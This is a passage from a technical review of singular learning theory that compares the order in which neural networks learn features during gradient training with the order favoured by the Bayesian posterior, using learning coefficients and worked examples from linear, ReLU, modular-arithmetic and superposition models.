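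The best-understood case is reduced-rank regression, which describes fully connected linear networks. Aoyagi and Watanabe derived its learning coefficients in 2005. Drton and Plummer's table of these values for three inputs and five outputs also gives the penalty for each added rank.

| Rank of the target | λ if the width equals the rank | Cost of the last rank | λ if the width is 3 | Cost of the last rank |
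|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | 4.5 | |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 1 |

When the width equals the rank, λ is half the dimension of the set of matrices of that rank. Each new mode must be orthogonal to the earlier ones, so it has fewer possible directions and adds less to λ than the previous mode did. With N inputs and M outputs, increasing the rank from r − 1 to r adds (N + M + 1)/2 − r to λ.

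In a network of width 3, even unused neurons contribute to λ, because their weights must together have almost no effect on the output. In this example, each unused neuron contributes 1.5 when the target is zero. Learning a mode replaces part of that contribution, so the net increase in λ is smaller.

The difference affects the predicted order. In the width-3 network, each added rank increases the penalty by the same amount, so modes with different loss drops enter one at a time. If the width equals the rank, the posterior passes through every rank only if the first loss drop is more than 1.4 times the second and the second is more than 1.67 times the third. If all three drops are equal, the three modes enter together.

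In some networks, the last rank adds very little to the free energy. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restates a general formula for linear networks of any depth. For four inputs, four outputs and four hidden neurons, it gives λ = 6, 7, 7.5, 8 and 8 for ranks zero to four. The fourth rank leaves λ unchanged and adds only about log log n to the free energy, or about 2 for a thousand samples.

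### ReLU, quadratic and modular-arithmetic networks

Much less is known about nonlinear networks. For two-layer ReLU networks, Aoyagi groups the hidden neurons by where they are active and adds up a reduced-rank coefficient for each group to get λ. A neuron with a bias that forms its own group adds (N + M)/2. It has N + M + 1 weights, counting the bias, but one is subtracted before halving because scaling the input weights and bias up and the output weights down by the same factor doesn't change the function.

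*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) derives a similar formula for quadratic networks without biases. Each active neuron contributes (N + M − 1)/2, provided the neurons are in general position and the network is not too wide. For modular addition with one-hot inputs, N = 2p and M = p, which gives (3p − 1)/2 per active neuron.

That value appears slightly too high for one-hot inputs. A neuron in this task depends on a and b only through the sum of one weight for a and one weight for b. Adding a constant to all the weights for a and subtracting it from all the weights for b leaves the function unchanged, so the contribution is at most (3p − 2)/2.

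A larger difficulty is that the six or more neurons that learn one frequency together are not in general position, because they share that frequency and have coordinated phases. Cullen and colleagues note that such relations can lower λ, so we cannot calculate how much a frequency adds to λ by multiplying one neuron's contribution by six.

The Bayesian penalty for an added feature also depends on how much the neurons contributed to λ before they learned anything. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) bounds λ from above for a wide range of smooth activations. For a quadratic network with a zero target and not too many neurons, the bound per neuron is the smaller of N/4 and M/2, which is p/2 in modular addition. The paper's results for polynomial activations do not cover targets that already require some hidden neurons, which is the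 case we would need after the first drop in the loss.

For trained networks, researchers usually estimate λ by sampling. Lau and colleagues run noisy gradient descent near a solution and measure how far the average loss rises above the loss at the solution. They multiply this rise by n/log n to get the estimate.

Two sets of estimates of λ for modular addition disagree about the effect of width. Cullen and colleagues found that λ grew in proportion to the width of quadratic networks, even though networks of every width they trained eventually generalized. Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, found only a small increase with network size. In both projects, λ grew linearly with p in networks that generalized. In networks that memorized a random operation, Panickssery and Vaintrob found that λ grew roughly quadratically with p, as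 does the number of pairs to memorize.

They also counted the circuits in each trained network, the separate groups of weights that perform the addition at different frequencies. For the largest p they tried, the number of circuits ranged from four to seven, but the estimates of λ stayed within about 10% of each other. If this held generally, an extra frequency would add almost nothing to λ. Their explanation depends on one or a few circuits being enough to solve the task, which makes the others redundant. Kunin and colleagues studied networks trained with the squared loss, where each frequency in the target lowers the loss separately, so the result may not apply to those networks.

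### Why the posterior does not describe training

The entry rule describes what happens as the number of samples grows, but training normally runs over time on a fixed data set. Cullen and colleagues explicitly avoid equating sample size with training time. The rule also omits the initial weights and the utility, both of which determine jump times in AGF.

Plateaus raise a further problem because Lau and colleagues define the local learning coefficient at a minimum, whereas a plateau occurs near a saddle. In the one-neuron model, the loss at the origin exceeds the loss at nearby points where uv is small and positive. The set of weights with loss at most ε above the saddle's contains all these points, so its volume does not shrink to zero with ε and there is no exponent to measure.

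One solution is to compare separate models, one for each set of features, because the best fit of a narrow network is a minimum within that model. For linear networks, this gives the penalties of 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5 in the table. Another is to keep the full width but treat the target as containing only the features learned so far, which gives each rank a penalty of 1. The Bayesian order can therefore depend on which comparison we choose.

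Researchers also apply the sampling estimator at points that are not minima. Panickssery and Vaintrob restricted the sampling to directions perpendicular to the gradient to keep it from quickly moving to a region of lower loss. They caution that the resulting numbers are sensitive to the settings and have no exact theoretical counterpart. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different measure of local volume that does not require a minimum.

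### Bayesian and dynamical transitions in a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) compares the two processes directly. Its network compresses six inputs, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two hidden dimensions and reconstructs them through a ReLU. The network uses the same weight matrix for compression and reconstruction, so AGF does not cover it. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and at many critical points the arrows form a regular polygon.

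The five-sided solution has a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7. The six-sided one has a lower loss, 0.04819, but a higher λ, 8.5, because it fixes three more parameters. The simple entry rule predicts a switch between them near n = 445. Chen and colleagues also included a constant term from the prior, which penalizes the larger weights of the six-sided solution, and predicted a switch at n = 601. When they sampled from the posterior, using ten data sets for each sample size, the switch occurred between n = 600 and n = 700. This is good evidence for the free energy formula in a small network, and shows how much the prior can matter. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that a different prior can delay or eliminate such a transition.

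Chen and colleagues then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 samples. They started one set of runs close to a four-sided solution so that training would pass through critical points with high loss, and another set of 400 runs from posterior samples for n = 100. The loss plateaued at the values of known critical points, and when it dropped, the estimate of λ usually rose. Neither set of runs started from vanishingly small random weights.

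They never observed SGD moving from the five-sided to the six-sided solution, although they had confirmed that switch in the posterior. By their formula, the posterior odds at 1,000 samples favour the six-sided solution by more than 1,000 to 1. A switch that the posterior strongly favours can therefore be rare or absent in training, for example because a region of high loss separates the two solutions.

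Chen and colleagues proposed a connection in the other direction, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It states that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some sample size. They judged this likely for most of the transitions they saw, but the analysis was inconclusive for two where the posterior's switch would occur at a small sample size, because the constant terms have a large effect there.

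Even if the hypothesis is correct, it implies little about the order of transitions. If we ignore the constant terms, every transition that lowers the loss and raises λ has a Bayesian counterpart at some sample size n. The Bayesian and training orders agree only if these sample sizes increase along the training path, which means that each step must lower the loss by less per unit of added λ than the step before. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in the sequences they observed, although it was weak for one pair of steps. Many of the λ values were estimates, and some estimates for the flattest critical points were negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient.

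### Can noise close the gap?

Gradient descent with suitable random noise, known as Langevin dynamics, samples from the posterior if it runs long enough. If the noise in SGD had the same effect, training would eventually reach the solutions with the lowest free energy. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds little reason in advance to expect SGD to behave this way, but notes growing experimental evidence that it favours solutions with low λ.

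*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) found that, in these networks, noise that depends on the current weights models SGD better than Langevin noise does. If the weights are assumed to be balanced and aligned, SGD changes how long each transition takes, but the network still learns the modes from strongest to weakest.

Gradient flow has no noise, so it can remain in a local minimum forever. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) therefore warns that letting the training time go to infinity and removing the noise may give different results depending on which is done first. In the paper's experiments, Bayesian theory agreed with ordinary training only after the researchers excluded the runs that got stuck.

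Training can also move toward lower complexity. Cullen and colleagues trained quadratic networks of width 1,024 on modular addition with p = 53, averaging the results over 100 random starts. The networks fitted the training data early but generalized much later, a delay known as grokking. The estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on new data improved. Bayesian learning would not produce a switch that lowers both λ and the loss on new data at any sample size, unless the constant terms favour the memorizing solution when n is small.

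## Does the learning order follow loss reduction per feature?

AGF ranks features by jump time. We can also rank them by how much each lowers the loss, or by how much each lowers the loss per unit of added complexity. The last ranking is roughly the order in which features enter the Bayesian posterior as data accumulate. The three rankings agree in some of the solved models, but they can disagree even in a regression with two uncorrelated inputs. If they always agreed, training from small weights would in effect trade fit against complexity as the posterior does.

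The table below lists the formulas for utility and loss drop from Kunin and colleagues, Town and colleagues, and Marchetti and colleagues. Where λ is known, the last column shows how much λ increases when we compare separate models, one for each set of features.

| Model and feature | Maximal utility | Loss drop | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal linear network, uncorrelated inputs: input with variance v and a coefficient of size b | vb/2 | vb²/2 | ½ |
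| Fully connected linear network, N uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, M outputs: k-th mode, strength σ | σ/2 | σ²/2 | (N + M + 1)/2 − k |
| ReLU network, n orthogonal points: neuron whose unfitted labels have root summed square Y | Y/(2n) | Y²/(2n) | λ unknown; one neuron |
| Linear attention, N examples, d input dimensions: k-th component, eigenvalue e (all eigenvalues sum to T) | Ne²/(3√3) | Ne²/(2T + 2(N + 1)e) | d − k + ½ |
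| Modular addition, odd p: frequency of magnitude X | √(2/(27p³)) X³ | X²/p | λ unknown; six neurons suffice |
| Composition of k elements from a group of size g: representation of dimension n | proportional to S^(k+1)/(Cn)^((k−1)/2) | CnF²/(2g) | λ unknown; (k + 1)2^k n^(k+1) neurons suffice |

In the last row, S is the largest stretching factor of the representation's Fourier coefficient, F² is the sum of its squared entries, and C is 1 for real representations and 2 for others. The entry for linear attention comes from counting dimensions. With k heads, the prediction depends on a d × d matrix of rank k. The set of such matrices has dimension k(2d − k), and λ is half of that.

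### Models in which the rankings agree

In a diagonal linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, all three rankings are the same. Utility and loss drop both grow with the size of the coefficient, and every coefficient adds ½ to λ.

In linear attention, components with larger eigenvalues have both higher utility and larger loss drops. The same is true of frequencies with larger Fourier magnitudes in modular addition when p is odd. Sorting features by jump time therefore gives the same order as sorting them by loss drop, unless an uneven random initialization changes the order of the jump times, as it can when κ = 3.

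We don't know how much each frequency adds to λ, but when p is prime we can compare frequencies by symmetry. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant turns each correct sum into another correct sum, and a suitable constant turns any frequency into any other. If the encoding contains every frequency, a linear change of weights can compensate for their different magnitudes. At full width, the first frequency therefore adds the same amount to λ whichever one it is, so the strongest frequency ranks first on all three measures. Symmetry alone doesn't determine the order of later frequencies, because not all pairs of frequencies are equivalent.

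Even when the rankings agree, the posterior may not favour the solution at every plateau. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, Martin and colleagues proved that between drops in the loss, a linear network computes the correlation matrix with only its strongest modes kept. This is also the best fit of that rank, so the posterior never favours a weaker mode over a stronger one. But the posterior can skip a rank when two modes have similar strengths, whereas gradient flow pauses between any two modes of unequal strength if the starting weights are small enough.

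The earlier linear attention example, with eigenvalues 2 and 1 and ten examples per sequence, also has a plateau that the posterior skips. The first component lowers the loss by 0.8 and adds 1.5 to λ, while the second lowers it by 0.36 and adds only 0.5. The second component therefore lowers the loss more per unit of λ, so the posterior does not favour the one-component solution at any sample size.

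### Unequal variances reverse the order

In the earlier regression with two uncorrelated inputs, x₁ has variance 4 and a true coefficient of 1, while x₂ has variance 1 and a true coefficient of 3. The initial gradients are 4 and 3, so a diagonal linear network learns x₁ at accelerated time 0.25 and x₂ at 0.33. Learning x₁ reduces the loss by 2 and learning x₂ reduces it by 4.5, so the network learns the feature with the smaller loss reduction first.

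The Bayesian order follows the loss drops because each coefficient adds ½ to λ. To calculate sample sizes, suppose the labels have noise of variance 100. This calculation is illustrative and does not come from the literature.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated jump time | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Drop in squared loss | 2 | 4.5 |
| Drop in log loss per sample | 0.02 | 0.045 |
| Increase in λ | ½ | ½ |
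| Sample size at which it enters the posterior | about 120 | about 41 |

Between 41 and 120 samples, the posterior favours a model that uses only x₂. Training instead passes through the model that uses only x₁, which the posterior never favours. Both training steps still satisfy the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, because each has a sample size at which the posterior would make the same switch. This size is about 120 for the first step and 41 for the second, so it decreases along the training path.

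The two orders describe different experiments. The jump times are calculated assuming enough data for accurate gradients. When a coefficient enters the posterior, its estimate is only about √(log n) standard errors from zero, or about two in this example. A network trained on such a small sample would have noisy gradients and could learn the inputs in either order.

If x₁ has q times the variance of x₂, and x₂'s coefficient is r times x₁'s, the network learns x₁ first when q is greater than r. But x₁ lowers the loss less than x₂ does when q is less than r². The learning order therefore conflicts with the order of loss reduction whenever q is between r and r², as it is here, where q is 4 and r is 3.

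Utility depends on the units of the inputs, so changing the units of x₁ can remove the conflict. If we record x₁ in units twice as large, its initial gradient falls from 4 to 2 and the network learns x₂ first. The loss reductions and the Bayesian order stay the same.

Cullen and colleagues note that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the local learning coefficient unchanged. Gradient flow, however, depends on the coordinates, so such a change can alter the training order without altering the losses or learning coefficients. A rule that uses only those quantities therefore cannot predict the order in general.

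The result also holds within a single model. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) uses the loss a²b² to illustrate a learning coefficient λ of ½ with multiplicity 2. A diagonal neuron whose target coefficient is zero has this kind of loss. If the target coefficient is not zero, λ is still ½, but the multiplicity is 1. In a network that always keeps both neurons, learning a target coefficient therefore leaves λ unchanged and adds only log log n to the free energy.

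Both coefficients still have the same penalty, so the one that reduces the loss more enters first. But the exact sample sizes become unreliable, because log log n is only about 1.5 at a hundred samples. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) cautions that the log log n and constant terms can be comparable in size to the terms that dominate at large n, and calls the emphasis on λ a starting point for the theory.

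### What Conjecture 4.1 assumes about order

The conflict between utility and loss drop also affects Conjecture 4.1, Kunin and colleagues' formula for fully connected linear networks. Its jump times come from the singular values of the correlation between inputs and residual, while its functions and loss levels come from reduced-rank regression, which adds the mode with the largest remaining loss drop. If the two criteria give different modes, the formula combines the jump time of one mode with the loss drop of another.

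We can see this by giving the two inputs separate outputs, y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = 3x₂. The singular values are 4 for the first output and 3 for the second, and the loss drops are again 2 and 4.5. The formula assigns the drop of 4.5 to time 0.25.

| | First drop | Second drop |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture 4.1 as printed | 4.5 at time 0.25 | 2 at time 0.31 |
| Gradient flow, by direct calculation | 2 at time 0.25 | 4.5 at time 0.33 |

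The direct calculation is simplest when the starting weights are diagonal. The outputs then train separately, each according to a logistic equation, and reach their targets at times 1/4 and 1/3.

For random starting weights, we can study the flow near the saddle where the network has learned only y₁. There, the active part of the network turns from y₁ toward y₂ at a rate of about 0.85, which lowers the loss further, while the dormant part grows toward y₂ at a rate of 3. If the network has at least two hidden neurons, it therefore learns y₂ with the dormant part and keeps y₁. With only one hidden neuron, it would eventually replace y₁ with y₂.

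Kunin and colleagues say that the conjecture recovers the earlier result of Gidel and colleagues when the input covariance and the correlation matrix commute, as they do in this example. But it does so only if the mode with the largest singular value also has the largest loss drop. When the matrices do not commute, the formula relies on the same assumption in every round. Kunin and colleagues' simulations used random targets and matched the predictions well, so ranking modes by singular value and by loss drop presumably gave the same order in those runs.

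The problem lies more in the conjecture than in the AGF procedure. AGF starts cost minimisation from the direction that the new piece has reached, and gradient flow started in exactly that direction stops after learning y₁. The conjecture instead uses the best solution of the same rank. However, the example also conflicts with AGF's assumption that the active part settles at a local minimum before the next activation, because y₁ alone is a saddle of the rank-one problem.

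### Group composition and the number of neurons

In group composition, utility and loss reduction can order features differently even when every feature is equally strong in the encoding. For two elements of D₃ with centred one-hot inputs, the selection rule puts the sign representation, which lowers the loss by 1/12, ahead of the two-dimensional one, which lowers it by 1/3.

The sign representation could still be the better choice per unit of complexity, because a network can learn it with fewer neurons. The general construction of Marchetti and colleagues uses 12 neurons for the sign representation and 96 for the two-dimensional one. Dividing each loss drop by its number of neurons gives 0.0069 for the sign representation and 0.0035 for the two-dimensional one, so the sign representation comes first, as it does in training.

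For one-hot inputs, ranking features by loss drop per neuron gives the same order as the selection rule whenever all the representations are real, for any group and sequence length, because the loss drop per neuron is then proportional to the square of the rule's score. The two orders can differ if some representations are complex. In addition modulo 4, for example, the rule puts frequency 2, which is real, before frequency 1, which is complex. But frequency 1 lowers the loss twice as much, and both frequencies have the same number of neurons under the general formula, so frequency 1 has the larger loss drop per neuron.

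The comparison also depends on how efficiently we use the neurons. With the activation z², two neurons can compute a product, so two are enough for a real one-dimensional representation. A complex product takes three real multiplications, so it needs six neurons. The two-dimensional representation of D₃ requires the product of two 2 × 2 matrices, which Strassen's method computes with seven multiplications, or 14 neurons.

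| Feature | Loss drop | Neurons, general formula | Drop per neuron | Neurons, smaller construction | Drop per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D₃, sign | 0.083 | 12 | 0.0069 | 2 | 0.042 |
| D₃, two-dimensional | 0.333 | 96 | 0.0035 | 14 | 0.024 |
| Modulo 4, frequency 2 | 0.125 | 12 | 0.010 | 2 | 0.063 |
| Modulo 4, frequency 1 | 0.25 | 12 | 0.021 | 6 | 0.042 |

With the smaller constructions, the ranking by loss drop per neuron agrees with the selection rule in both groups. This makes a link between training order and complexity seem more plausible, but the result can easily change with the choice of neuron count.

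The number of neurons is only a proxy for λ. In the earlier linear network with three inputs and five outputs, each added rank takes one neuron, but λ increases by 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5. A neuron can also contribute to several features at once. For uncentred modular addition with odd p, Levine states that 2p − 1 neurons can fit the task exactly, or four for each frequency plus one that all the frequencies share. Centring the inputs rules out the shared neuron, because no single neuron can then produce a constant when p is odd.

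Calculating λ itself for these networks would be hard. Kurumadani notes that learning coefficients generally require a separate analysis for each model, and that the bounds from one existing method can be far from the known values. We don't know whether Fourier solutions have the lowest λ among exact fits in modular addition. Levine lists a local version of this question as an open problem, and the first case to check is p = 5 with nine neurons.

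### Growth carried over from earlier plateaus

For ReLU networks on orthogonal data, utility and loss drop always rank the dormant neurons in the same order. The learning order can still differ from this ranking because of growth from earlier plateaus, as it did in the four-point example.

The free energy of a solution depends on its loss, its complexity and the prior, but not on how training reached it. The Bayesian comparison for the next step is therefore the same for two networks on the same plateau, even if their dormant neurons have different lengths and they go on to learn different features.

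The effect can be larger when κ = 3. In modular addition, Kunin and colleagues show that the wait for a frequency is at least a quantity inversely proportional to the length of the longest dormant neuron times the cube of the frequency's magnitude. If the two strongest remaining frequencies have magnitudes 5 and 4, and each has one well-aligned neuron, the neuron for the weaker frequency activates first when it is more than 1.95 times as long as the other at the start of the plateau.

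Carried-over growth does not always change the order. In a diagonal linear network with uncorrelated inputs, learning one coefficient leaves the gradients of the others unchanged. Each dormant coefficient grows at a constant rate from the start of training, so comparing only the gradients gives the same order.

### When the rankings must agree

For a neuron with a fixed direction, the largest loss drop is U²/(2Q), where U is its utility and Q is the average squared output at length one. Let c be the amount that the feature adds to λ. The loss drop per unit of added complexity is then U²/(2Qc). For single-neuron features, all three rankings must agree under these conditions:

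- Utility determines the order of jump times, as it does for κ = 2 when the starting weights shrink to zero and the neurons align quickly.
- Learning one feature does not change the utility, loss drop or added complexity of another.
- Q is the same for every feature.
- c is the same for every feature.

Jump time then falls as U rises, while the loss drop and the drop per unit of complexity are both proportional to U². The diagonal network with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance meets all four conditions. With unequal variances, Q differs between inputs, which is enough to reverse the order.

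These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The rankings still agree if Q and c vary only slightly and the utilities are far apart. The second condition excludes targets whose parts the network can learn only in a fixed sequence. For these targets, Levine reports that the wait before each stage depends on how many inputs the network must combine at once at that stage.

### Measurements of complexity during training

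The most direct comparison between steps in training and the learning coefficient λ comes from the toy model of superposition. Chen and colleagues described the falling loss and rising λ estimates as "opposing staircases". Their values also allow a sharper test of whether training takes the largest loss drop for a given increase in λ.

Some SGD runs moved from the five-sided solution to a version of it with a positive bias for the unused sixth input. This version predicts a constant value for that input. It has the same λ as the six-sided solution but a much higher loss.

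| Solution | Loss | λ | Loss drop from the five-sided solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-sided | 0.06874 | 7 | |
| Five-sided with a positive bias | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 0.00694 |
| Six-sided | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 0.02055 |

For the same increase in λ, the six-sided solution lowers the loss three times as much, yet Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move to it. If we ignore constant terms, the posterior would give the extra bias more weight than the plain five-sided solution only above about 1,600 samples. The runs used 1,000, at which the odds are about 30 to 1 against the step that training took. The constant terms could change these odds considerably, but the gap in loss between the two alternatives is large.

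The usual definition of λ does not apply at a saddle, so we first need a suitable quantity to measure for saddle-to-saddle training from small weights. Levine poses finding one as an open problem for deep linear networks. He suggests measuring the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and using the exponent with which this volume shrinks as ε decreases.

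This exponent cannot produce the expected staircase because it is at most 1 at every saddle. Near a saddle, the weights with the same loss as the saddle form a surface that separates higher losses from lower ones, and the volume close to this surface shrinks no faster than ε. In the one-neuron model, the exponent is 1 at the origin and ½ at the minimum, so it falls as the network learns. In the linear network with three inputs and five outputs, it would stay at or below 1 on every plateau and then jump to 7.5 at the end. Comparing separate models gives the full staircase, with steps at 0, 3.5, 6 and 7.5.

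The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is well defined at a saddle. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) tracked its eigenvalues in a linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. As the network learned each of two modes, one or more negative eigenvalues became positive. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a direct calculation gives four negative eigenvalues at the origin, one after the network has learned the first mode, and none after it has learned the second. This count is the number of independent directions in which the loss still decreases, so it shows that the plateaus are saddles but does not measure the complexity of the solution.

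*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked estimates of λ in larger networks. The paper divided training into stages at the points where the λ curve levels off, and found similar stages in independent runs. But because the stage boundaries come from the λ curve, the stages are not independent evidence that complexity rises when the loss drops. The paper says that the general connection between Bayesian learning and stages of training "remains to be understood".

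Other measures of complexity may move in the opposite direction. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, measured how many dimensions are needed to approximate the outputs of all the hidden neurons. They call this effective width, but Zhang and colleagues use that term to describe the function the whole network computes. A network can have very varied neurons and still compute a simple function.

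Singh and colleagues proved that a network can need far more of this variety to find a function than to represent it. Their main example is the product of k out of D inputs, each equal to 1 or −1. Once the relevant inputs are known, a number of neurons proportional to k can represent the product, however large D is. To find those inputs from gradients with errors of size τ, the network needs an initial width of order D^(k−1)τ². This result holds up to logarithmic factors and uses a version of the measure that ignores the signs of the weights. With D = 100, k = 3 and τ = 0.1, the required width is about 100, ignoring constants.

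If the gradient error shrinks as the network sees more fresh samples, the same result implies that a narrower network needs proportionally more samples, so width trades off against training time. Singh and colleagues also cite empirical studies in which the complexity of the representation rose and then fell. The extra complexity may help the network find a solution and then become unnecessary.

The two quantities measure different things, so this does not contradict the rising λ in stepwise training. A claim that complexity increases during training therefore has to specify the measure. The theorem also has little direct bearing on AGF, which assumes exact gradients. When τ is zero, the bound requires no minimum width.

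### The case for and against a Bayesian reading

The best argument for reading training as a Bayesian tradeoff is that training and Bayesian learning often pass through the same solutions in the same general direction. In the superposition model, Chen and colleagues found that the same critical points explain both SGD's plateaus and where the posterior concentrates. In linear networks with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the solution at each plateau is the best fit of its rank, and both processes add the strongest modes first.

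Bayesian learning can also produce features suddenly. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) studies the posterior of two-layer nonlinear networks trained with Langevin noise. At finite width, its theory predicts an abrupt transition at which the network aligns with the target. The basic version of the theory roughly predicted the noise level or sample size at which this happens, but greatly underestimated how much generalization improves. Adding self-reinforcing selection of relevant input features brought the predictions into line with the trained networks.

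Levine mentions a more formal connection from Khan and Rue, who derived SGD and many other optimisers as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. For a model that can represent the true distribution, Watanabe's theory gives an expected generalization error of about λ/n for Bayesian prediction. If training favoured the same solutions as the posterior, λ could help explain why trained networks generalize.

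The case against is stronger for predicting which feature the network learns next. Changing the units of one input reverses the training order but does not change the Bayesian order. The next step also depends on growth carried over from earlier in training, and in the superposition model SGD took a step that reduced the loss by only a third as much as another available step with the same increase in λ. The transitions that Göring and colleagues describe occur as noise or sample size changes, so they do not establish an order in training time. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* says that the theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its connection to the stages of SGD is only a conjecture.

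It is easier to defend the weaker reading that training tends to move from simple solutions with high loss to more complex ones with lower loss. The regression with unequal variances fits this reading, since each step lowers the loss and adds ½ to λ when we compare separate models. But any process that added useful coefficients one at a time would fit it too, even one that added them in random order. To support a specifically Bayesian tradeoff, we would need cases where the loss drop per unit of λ predicts the next feature and utility does not.
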